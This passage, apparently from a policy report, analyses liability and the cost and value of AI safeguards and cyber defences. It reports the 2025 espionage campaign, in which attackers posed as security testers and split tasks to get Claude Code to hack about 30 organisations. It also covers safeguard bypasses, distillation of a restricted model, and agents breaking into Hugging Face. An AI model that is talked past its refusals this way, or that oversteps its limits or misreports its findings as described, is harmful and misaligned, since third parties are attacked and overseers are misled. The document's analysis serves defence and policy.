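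Nguyen and colleagues, like Porcaro, favour joint and several liability, in their case for careless deployers and users of generative AI. This would help the victim when blame moves from the AI to a user with no money, because the deployer would owe the user's share too. But if blame moves to the victim, the court deducts the victim's share before anyone pays, so a hacked company would still need to show the jury which precautions it had taken and why the missing ones would have made little difference.

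## What model safeguards prevent and what they cost

Making developers pay reduces attacks only if their safeguards prevent some, however judges and jurors divide the blame. Supporters point to criminals whom developers caught and banned. Opponents reply that a banned criminal opens another account or downloads another model. Both happen, but the two sides disagree about how often, and about how much harder a ban makes the criminal's work.

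### Blocked requests and prevented harm

A safeguard's marginal effect is how much it reduces harm after attackers have turned to whatever else they can use. A developer can count blocked requests, but blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. If a criminal gets the same code from another model ten minutes later, the safeguard has almost no effect on that attack.

A rough formula for the marginal effect, M, is

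M = rH(1 − se)

H is the yearly harm that criminals would do with the developer's model if it had no safeguard, and r is the share of that harm due to criminals whom the safeguard stops. Some of the stopped criminals carry on by other means. s is their share of the harm that all the stopped criminals would have done, and e is the fraction of their usual damage that they still manage to do.

In the earlier example of a design defect, the attack-code filter cost $40 million a year, including the honest work it blocked, and criminals using the model did $200 million of damage. Suppose the filter blocks criminals responsible for 60% of that damage, or $120 million. If half of them switch to an equally good model, the filter prevents $60 million of damage, which is more than it costs. If three-quarters switch, it prevents only $30 million, which is less than it costs. But if all of them switch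 to a model that is half as useful to them, the filter again prevents $60 million, so it can be worth having even when every blocked criminal finds another model.

Developers can estimate r by testing their own safeguards. They know much less about s and e, because they have no record of what criminals do after leaving.

Most safeguards also work on only some of the routes to harm.

| Safeguard | Criminal using a hosted model | Criminal using a downloaded model | Agent attacking without being told to |
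|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Stop requests that look harmful | Criminal can train them away | Help if the developer leaves them on |
| Monitoring and bans | Catch suspicious patterns and end access | No effect | Alert staff, who can halt the agent |
| Identity checks | Make it harder to return after a ban | No effect | Little effect |
| Restricted access | Keeps most criminals away from the model | Works only until someone publishes the weights | Little effect on the developer's own tests |

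Identity checks would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI knew who was running the agents that broke in. Against that kind of breach, the most important safeguards are a sealed test environment and staff who act on alerts.

### How well refusals hold

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the ones it flags as dangerous. Neither is reliable against a determined expert. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the safeguards were getting harder to bypass. For questions about biological weapons, the testers needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

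Seven hours would deter many criminals but hardly any governments. Safeguards are also easier to design for biology than for hacking, because few honest people need detailed help with a dangerous virus, while programmers routinely ask about software flaws. Comparable public figures for hacking are scarce. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said that releasing its Mythos model to everyone would require safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to stop defenders. It said it had not yet built such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had.

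Since then, Anthropic has mostly traded precision for strength. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company released the same underlying system to the public as Fable 5, with a block on "dual-use" security work, meaning work that could help either attackers or defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they "block most cyber work". Such a filter may stop a large share of criminals, but it also turns away many legitimate users, who then have to find help elsewhere.

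### The 2025 espionage campaign

A refusal is based on one request, or at most one conversation. Account monitoring looks for patterns over days and across accounts, so it can catch people whom refusals miss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case in unusual detail.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group, and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and to write and use the code to exploit it, while a human took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

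Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the spies said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Each task also looked innocent on its own. The sustained pattern of activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of the organisations it targeted.

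The bans cannot be credited with saving all the other targets, because some may have had good defences. Claude also hindered the spies by claiming to have found logins that did not work and secrets that turned out to be public. The group relied mainly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so it could probably have continued with another model or by hand, though more slowly. For a state-backed group with its own staff, s is likely to be near one, and the marginal effect depends on how much losing Claude slowed the group down, which nobody outside it knows.

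A ban also doesn't remove an intruder already inside a network. Anthropic saw signs that the spies had handed their access to other teams for longer operations. For the organisations already hacked, the warning may therefore have been more useful than the bans, since it let them cancel stolen logins and look for intruders. This benefit is easy to overlook when counting what monitoring prevents. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer could have warned anyone.

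Such bans are now routine. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. It found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes from Anthropic's research that AI lets people with little skill work at the level of much more capable attackers. Bans should hurt these people most, because they depend on the model and may not know how to set up a replacement.

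The firm also warns that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may use other models to avoid its monitoring. The 832 accounts therefore over-represent people who made no effort to avoid it. Monitoring catches many attackers, but the number of accounts does not measure how many attacks it prevented.

### Identity checks and resold accounts

A ban does little to stop a criminal who can open a new account in five minutes. Identity checks are meant to make that harder. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security researchers abilities that it withholds from ordinary accounts. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in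 with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret held in a physical device. Anyone who refuses goes back to standard access.

The passkey prevents a thief who steals an approved researcher's password from gaining the researcher's privileges, which the ID check alone would not do. It does less against a researcher who sells access on purpose, and it would not stop a spy agency that could supply a real person with real documents and a plausible employer.

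Attackers buy access to hosted models from resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber threats, had seen a sharp increase in these attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, which are programs that direct AI agents, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software send requests to a hosted model, and a reseller passes other people's requests through accounts it has opened with the developer.

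Whether attackers use open models or buy access from resellers affects who should pay. A developer can't control what a criminal does with an open model. A criminal who buys from a reseller has evaded the identity check but is still using the developer's computers, so the developer can still read and refuse his requests. If most of the new attacks came through resellers, that would be a reason to expect more of developers that host their models. Martin gives no breakdown, so the NCSC's account supports the claim that attackers have alternatives but doesn't show how many are beyond developers' control.

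### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic went further with Mythos and withheld it from nearly everyone. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic gave the preview version to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company said the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

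On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a repair by one of them might protect many more people than a repair by a typical company.

A restricted release buys time, and what the time is worth depends on how fast defenders use it. Suppose flaws take four months on average to find, repair and patch everywhere, with a constant fraction of the remaining ones disappearing each month. The share still open after T months is then

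e^(−T/4)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A head start of three months leaves 47% of the flaws for attackers with an equivalent model, six months leaves 22%, and a year leaves 5%. If the average repair took a year instead, the same six months would leave 61%.

Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The head start would then last eight to fourteen months, counted from the April announcement.

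Defenders have found flaws much faster than they have repaired them. According to *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026), Anthropic counted more than 129,000 flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, 33,000 of them serious. Most of these are probably real, judging by an earlier batch from open-source programs. Anthropic reported that checkers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in that batch that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were genuine and 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. But Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

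In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, published on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company had reason to call the project a success, so the concession deserves some weight. Restricting Mythos may still have been worthwhile, because otherwise criminals could have been using it to search for the same flaws since April.

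Some evidence also suggests that the restriction held. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that these involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that Fable or Mythos class models were involved in only one case, of distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). The criminals may have been unable to get access to the stronger models, or weaker ones may have been good enough for them. The Next Web's heading for the section on cyberattacks, "Cheaper attacks, not new ones", fits the second explanation.

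The exception matters more than one would expect from its number, because if someone trains a rival model on a restricted model's answers and then publishes the rival's weights, the restriction will only have caused a delay.

### What attackers can use instead

How much blocked attackers lose depends on how good the best freely available model is. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months. Six months later, it warned that open-weight models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

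The gap varies by task. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. The evaluators compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about two months and six weeks earlier, respectively. They found that Kimi performed competitively on structured security tasks but was worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. A gang that wants a model to run familiar tools against a poorly defended company might therefore lose almost nothing by switching, while a group looking for an unknown flaw in a bank's software would lose more.

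The first kind of attack seems to be the one growing. The NCSC said that the attacks it had seen exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. The agents made the work faster, cheaper and more thorough. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it. Someone with such a framework needs much less skill to replace a hosted model than the spies of 2025 would have needed, which weakens the hope that bans work especially well against amateurs.

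So e is probably high over these months for ordinary intrusions and lower for the most difficult ones. But an average gap of a few months understates what safeguards on the best models protect, because those models keep improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If open-weight models stay six months behind, attackers who have to rely on them will always lack the latest six months of progress. That delay may be worth a great deal when progress is fast, though it hardly matters when progress is slow.

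The case for safeguards therefore depends on how far a model is ahead of free alternatives. A strict filter on a hosted model stops few attacks and annoys many customers if the model is no better than a free download, but it may prevent a lot of harm for a while if the model is far ahead of anything free. A developer could therefore reasonably relax some refusals as open models catch up. A court that then judged the developer by the standards that applied when the model was released would be requiring a precaution that no longer worked.

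### What safeguards cost

Developers bear part of the cost by paying for classifiers, investigators and checks on customers. Anthropic researchers reported in early 2025 that an early classifier system cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. The system increased computing use by about 24% and added 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests that the model refused. Later versions have cost less to run.

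Refusals would rise more for hacking questions, because so many honest requests resemble criminal ones. Suppose one security question in a thousand comes from a criminal, and a filter blocks 90% of those questions and 5% of the rest. Out of a million questions, it would block 900 criminal ones and 49,950 honest ones, or about 55 honest questions for each criminal one. Most of the honest users blocked would lose a few minutes, but some would be in the middle of an emergency.

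Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack records. According to Hugging Face, the work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that ran on the company's own computers.

Hugging Face said AI analysis took hours for a job that usually takes days, so a defender with no usable model might have lost days. Hugging Face is better placed than almost any other company to find a substitute, because sharing open models is its business. A hospital in the same position would have needed suitable computers and someone who could set up the model, and it would have had to think of trying it. The switch did have an advantage, because stolen login details in the records never left the company's own systems.

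Hugging Face complained that the attacker had followed no usage policy while safeguards blocked its own investigators. This is generally true of refusals, which restrict people who follow the rules and don't switch to another model. But the company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. Defenders who follow this advice pay for a model partly to work around developers' safeguards, and that expense should be counted as a cost of the safeguards.

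Access programmes for vetted defenders can reduce how much safeguards hinder defensive work. Anthropic has had three tiers of access since October 2026. As 정 describes them, the first is for public bodies, companies and universities doing defensive work such as analysing vulnerabilities. The second permits simulated attacks but limits tasks that could cause widespread damage. The third is for the few organisations that test the protection of systems such as power grids, aviation and payments between banks. Anthropic and the US government vet new applicants to this tier together, and Glasswing's existing members moved into it automatically.

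Vetting takes time and is slow to scale, however, and an organisation that has never needed a security model is unlikely to apply for one before it is attacked. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced abilities, but the 200 organisations with access at the time were at most 0.1% of that number. A foreign hospital or water company may also reasonably dislike relying on the American government's approval for its defences.

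Another approach is to give people a model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, some business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same terms. This approach keeps much of the benefit for defenders and gives criminals little to misuse, so it may be the safeguard that hinders routine defensive work least. It works less well for investigating a break-in, because investigators don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

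Developers have also paid for some of the defenders' work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos to Glasswing and related participants, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and in August announced another $35 million in credits for open-source projects. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, and they introduce future customers to the product. Under the April pricing, participants who had used up their credits would pay $25 for each million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Reading a billion tokens of code and writing 100 million would cost $37,500, which a bank could easily afford but most volunteers could not.

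### If open-weight developers also had duties

The weakest point in the case for charging developers who host their models is that competitors who publish their weights may owe nothing. Imposing duties on those competitors would prevent some harm directly. It would also make hosted safeguards more effective, because fewer of the criminals they stop could switch to an equally good model.

In the example of the $40 million filter, suppose that a rule for open-weight developers reduced the share of blocked criminals who switch to an equally good model from three-quarters to a half. The filter's marginal effect would rise from $30 million to $60 million with no change to the filter itself. A hosted developer could reasonably have left the filter out before the rule, but would be careless to leave it out afterwards. As in Varian's weakest-link problem, courts therefore need some view of what everyone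 else is doing before they can decide what to require of hosted developers.

The duties would have to apply before a model is published. A law could require the developer to test how well the model hacks, and to publish a dangerous model only after defenders had used it for some months. A six-month wait would give defenders the sort of head start Glasswing's partners had. The law could also require refusals that are harder to train away, but researchers have had limited success in making these last. Leaving material about software flaws out of the training data might work better, but it would also make the model worse at finding and repairing those flaws.

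None of this would affect models that people have already downloaded. It would help against future ones only if the rule covered the developers whose models attackers use, and the open-weight models in these cases, GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.5, are both Chinese. An American law could bind American developers, but attackers could still use the Chinese models. It could also stop American companies from hosting those models, which would inconvenience a gang that rents processors in the United States but not one that rents them elsewhere. Substantially reducing switching would probably require China's agreement, or at least similar rules there.

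Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, noted the irony that a Chinese open model had helped Hugging Face, an American company, deal with an intrusion by an American developer's agents while the United States was already considering a ban on such models. A ban would stop honest companies from using them but not ransomware gangs. Under a ban, Hugging Face would have lost the model it used to work out what the agents had done, and would have needed developers of hosted models to have a way to admit investigators in an emergency.

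## What target-side defences prevent and what they cost

A criminal who switches to another model still has to get past the target's own defences. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC judged that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen of the recent AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the full sentence, which covers the basics but also careful use of technical controls and modern approaches such as zero trust, a design in which a network checks every request, even one from inside.

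Some of these attacks look easy to prevent. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker simply asked an AI agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which lets a website visitor run commands on the site's database. Programmers have known how to avoid such flaws for more than twenty years.

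The NCSC assessed which defences would have worked but not how much they would have cost. Adding a second login check might cost a hospital a few thousand dollars, while replacing old scanners that no longer receive updates might cost millions. Both are good practice, but only skipping the login check is obviously negligent. Johnson reports that the NCSC and other experts blame decades of technical debt, meaning old and insecure systems that organisations kept putting off replacing. Those organisations saved money by waiting and now face some of the costs they deferred.

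Hindsight also makes prevention look cheaper than it would have been. Suppose a company has 200 weaknesses that would each cost $2,000 to fix, and an attacker uses one of them. An investigator can report that a $2,000 fix would have prevented the attack, but the company didn't know which weakness the attacker would choose, so it would have had to spend up to $400,000.

The NCSC can also judge only the attacks it knows about. Martin reports that it described the agents' activity as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. A week later it announced the "significant step up" in AI capability and, according to KBY Technologies, advised organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. Good practice may stop a smaller share of attacks by the newer models, and it will probably cost more.

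### How much particular defences help

Controlled experiments on security are rare, partly because few companies would leave half their machines unprotected for research. In one exception, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system to different kinds of training or none, then sent them fake phishing emails for eight months. The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7% lower, which shows that a company can spend money on a standard precaution and get almost no protection from it.

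The evidence for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, is much better. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Romero and colleagues studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of account takeover by 99.2%, and by 98.6% where the password had already leaked. The study was not randomised, and the researchers worked for a company that sells the product, but differences between customers are unlikely to explain all of such a large effect.

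The benefit to a whole organisation appears to be much smaller. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber claims. Organisations that required a second factor for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer an incident, a reduction of about 29%. The two results are compatible because a second factor protects an account from someone who has stolen its password but doesn't repair an unpatched server. Attackers can also get in through a single portal that was left without a second factor, as they did at Change Healthcare.

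Marsh McLennan also found that organisations that patched serious flaws within seven days were about half as likely to have an incident. Companies that patch quickly usually do other things well too, so patching may explain only part of the difference. If the billing company had a 5% yearly chance of a $4 million loss, fast patching would be worth up to $100,000 a year if it explained the whole difference, and $50,000 if it explained half.

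Backups reduce the damage from an attack more than the chance of one. For *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* (2024), the security company Sophos surveyed 2,974 people whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks. The median recovery cost was $375,000 where the backups had survived and $3 million where the attackers had compromised them. Much of the gap may be due to differences in how severe the attacks were, because an intruder who can reach the backups has probably reached everything else. Backups also don't help patients whose stolen records are already for sale.

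Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that organisations have basic defences: firewalls, secure settings, updates, access control and malware protection. The government reports that certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims. Organisations that seek a certificate are presumably more careful to begin with, so the scheme itself can't be credited with the full 92%. None of these studies included many attacks by AI agents. Their findings probably still apply to agents that use stolen passwords and known flaws, though agents may find a single unprotected machine more often than human attackers did.

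### How much a firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Let L be the company's loss from a breach, v the chance of a breach with no further spending, and S(z, v) the chance after it spends z. The company should choose z to maximise

(v − S(z, v))L − z

The first term is the expected loss that the spending prevents. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore stop spending when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss, as in the joint-care model.

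To get numbers, they chose two families of formulas for S. One is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)ᵝ

where α and β measure how well security spending works, and β is at least 1. With this formula, the best spending is never more than

(β/(β + 1))^(β + 1)

of vL, the expected loss with no further spending. That comes to 25% if β is 1 and 30% if β is 2, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. The other family, S = v^(αz + 1), has the same 37% limit. A company with an expected loss of $1 million should therefore spend no more than about $370,000 in either case.

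The 37% figure is a ceiling, not a recommended budget, and the best amount is often far below it. In the earlier example of a target that halves its risk with every $100,000 it spends, the expected loss was $4 million and the best spending was $479,000, or 12% of that loss.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling held for other formulas. Willemson (2006) showed in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not, with an example that meets their conditions but calls for spending 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing the conditions slightly brought the figure close to 100%. Spending above the ceiling could make sense when a defence is all or nothing. If a $600,000 replacement system would eliminate a $1 million expected loss, it is worth buying, and spending $370,000 on part of it might achieve nothing.

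The model also assumes that attackers don't respond to defences, although real ones move on to easier victims. L also includes only the company's own losses. A 2015 paper by Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues corrects for this, raising the spending ceiling by up to 37% of the expected losses to outsiders. Network Rail would bear so little of the loss from a disruption that this would raise its ceiling about fourteenfold.

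In the second family of formulas, modest spending barely helps a system that is almost certain to fail, as an old system may be, so the best security budget for it can be zero. A company in that position should consider disconnecting or replacing the system, options the model doesn't include.

### How long defenders have

Defence costs more when organisations have to act quickly. According to Surnow, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026, which makes a monthly patching schedule look useless. These figures probably come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation. Tom's Hardware reported that the Clock's mean had fallen to just over a day in 2026. Gerlach (2026), writing for the security company StackHawk, also gives an average of 2.3 years for 2018.

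Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* puts the median for 2018 at 771 days, or 2.1 years, so the 2.3 years is presumably the site's other measure, a trimmed mean. This averages the times left after removing the shortest 5% and longest 5%. The 2026 figure had changed by August, when Gerlach was reporting an average of minus 23 hours, which would mean that exploitation typically began before anyone had published the flaw.

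The trend is partly an artefact of the calculation. The Clock groups flaws by year, and a flaw published in 2026 cannot yet have a two-year delay. If attackers first use it in 2028, it will raise the 2026 average, but for now that average includes only the flaws they used quickly. The 2018 average can already include delays of up to eight years.

Early records are also poor. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, objects that almost nobody systematically tracked exploited flaws in 2018. If attackers used a flaw that year and nobody recorded it until 2021, the delay would look like three years. Zero Day Clock acknowledges that it covers only public exploits and may miss earlier, secret ones.

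VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) avoids the first problem by starting from the flaws that attackers were first known to use in a given period, however old they were. The security company found a median delay of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Attackers are getting faster on this measure too, but the change is far smaller than a fall from years to hours. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day they were published fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

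VulnCheck's 495 cases also give some idea of what faster patching could achieve.

| First known exploitation | Flaws | Share | Value of faster patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 116 | 23% | Too late for the first victims, but may protect later ones |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% | Large |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% | Small for anyone who already patches monthly |
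| More than a year after | 148 | 30% | None for anyone who installs patches at all |

For more than 60% of these flaws, even a slow organisation had at least a month to patch. The Zero Day Clock puts the average time to test and install a patch at about 20 days, which would have been quick enough for those flaws. Most of the benefit would come from getting the slowest organisations to patch within a month, rather than the fastest to patch within an hour.

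The most prominent flaws are harder to patch in time. Qualys, which sells patch-management tools, examined remediation records from 10,000 organisations. Of 52 high-profile flaws with complete timelines, 88% took longer to fix than attackers took to exploit them, and attackers had working exploits for half of the 52 before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Patching alone could not have protected the first victims of attacks that came before disclosure. Those victims needed defences that limit the damage an intruder can do after getting in, such as separated networks, monitoring and backups.

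### Sharing the repair of PHP

Two critical flaws in PHP, a free programming language, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI had helped to detect them. Repairing such flaws can involve many parties, because an estimated 70% of websites use PHP (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026).

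The PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October 2026, after word of them had leaked. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them four days earlier. Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a working exploit was already online and that security agencies told site owners to patch their systems or take them offline.

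Only the project's maintainers could write one fix for everyone, but they could not install it on other people's servers. On shared hosting, where many websites run on one company's machines, the hosting company could install it. In a hypothetical example, a host with 10,000 sites might spend $5,000 of staff time on the update, or 50 cents a site. If each site owner had to spend two hours on it at $40 an hour, the total would be $800,000. The hosting company is the cheapest cost avoider here, even if its contracts make site owners responsible for their own security.

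Owners who rent a bare server have to patch it themselves. InfoQ describes operators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had worked. Keeping a list of installed software costs little, and an owner without one can lose a day when even an hour's delay matters.

Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026) identifies sites on PHP 8.1 and older as the hardest cases. The official fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, so owners of sites on older versions had to upgrade, which can break a site's other code. A small shop might have to pay a developer several thousand dollars to rewrite a site that had seemed to work well. The owner could have upgraded earlier and under less pressure, but the developer who built the site and the host that kept offering the old version were better placed to know the upgrade was necessary.

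Some owners disrupted their own services without having suffered an attack. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). This does not show whether the rush to protect sites worked or the danger was smaller than people feared.

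The October repair also left one flaw partly open, which PHP patched in November along with six other critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Hosts and owners then had to install patches again. Whatever legal duties software makers have, a volunteer project could hardly pay for all that extra labour, but the companies that make money from PHP could pay for more testing.

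### When the repair causes the outage

A patch can shut down the system it protects. After a series of outages in November 2026, many people suspected that organisations were patching too fast. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that companies' patching was sometimes "creating short-term disruption". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress there was no indication that the outages were related.

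The official explanations differ. Microsoft blamed the 11 November failure of its email and office services on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network on 13 November stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November, and Apple blamed an internal update for a failure the next day.

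The National Security Agency's outage on 17 November is the only one that officials have directly linked to AI-discovered flaws. The agency said that a classified network had gone down during routine maintenance. Clayton told Fox News that some systems, including the agency's, did "not come back up" after patching that followed the PHP alert. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI, Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. It would be a mistake to attribute all of the month's disruption to defending against AI, although patching may have contributed to more of it than the companies have disclosed.

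The underlying problem is real even if it caused only one of these outages. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company tests systems by attacking them, told The Straits Times that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. An organisation has to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of rushing. Suppose testing takes d days, the daily chance of an attack through the flaw is h, and a successful attack costs L. An untested patch has an extra chance q of causing a failure that costs F. Installing it immediately is better if

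hdL > qF

If an organisation needs five days to test a patch and faces a 0.1% daily chance of an attack that would cost it $4 million, waiting costs $20,000 on average. If skipping the test adds a 2% chance of a $500,000 outage, that costs $10,000 on average, so the organisation should install the patch at once. But if the daily chance of an attack is only 0.01%, waiting costs $2,000 and the organisation should test first.

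American guidance follows similar reasoning. VulnCheck describes a directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is exposed to the public, easy to exploit automatically or already in use by attackers. A court applying the Hand formula would have to consider the same factors, because neither a week's delay nor a failed update is careless in itself.

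If a bank's untested patch fails, customers who can't make payments bear part of F, just as they would bear part of L after an attack. Making the bank liable for breaches but not for outages would encourage it to rush patches.

Choosing what to patch takes staff time. The Straits Times reports that researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. Suppose a company's software contained 2,000 of these flaws and each took an hour to fix at $60 an hour. Fixing all of them would cost $120,000. At the overall rate of exploitation, attackers would be likely to use about 27 of them, so the company would spend about $4,400 for each of those.

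Counting flaws can overstate the work of patching, because a single update often repairs many of them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, but its customers did not have to install 1,200 separate patches. However, a larger update changes more code at once, so it takes longer to test properly.

### Small organisations

Large organisations can spread the cost of a security team over many machines and customers. If a specialist costs $120,000 a year, the salary is 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $200 million and 6% for a clinic that takes in $2 million. If the clinic's expected loss from cyberattacks is $50,000 a year, then under Gordon and Loeb's ceiling it should spend at most about $18,400 a year on security, which is less than two months of the specialist's salary.

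The clinic may therefore be right, considering only its own costs and losses, not to employ a security specialist. It should still have some defences. A second login check and automatic updates cost little, and a company that serves a thousand clinics could monitor all of them for much less than a thousand specialists would cost. But a legal standard modelled on a bank's practices would require the clinic to take precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, unless most of that harm falls on patients.

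Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks. Few have access to the strongest security models, and a small firm that got access might not be able to pay for the computing or for someone to use the model. She points out that the White House had tried to bar foreign firms from Mythos. If security becomes another fixed cost, it could help large companies push out small ones.

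She proposes that AI companies, or trusted third parties, scan small customers' networks, much as Mythos 5 already scans some businesses' code. A scan could cost very little. But a clinic that receives a list of 300 flaws still needs someone to decide which ones matter, install the repairs and restart the appointment system if it fails. A service that included the repairs would help more, but it would also cost more.

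### How AI changes the price of defence

AI has made it much cheaper to test a network for weaknesses. The Zero Day Clock describes an experiment by Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which an AI agent called ARTEMIS tested a live network of about 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of ten human professionals. The agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. At those rates, a 100-hour test would cost $1,800 instead of $6,000, so a company could run three tests a year for less than the price of one by a professional.

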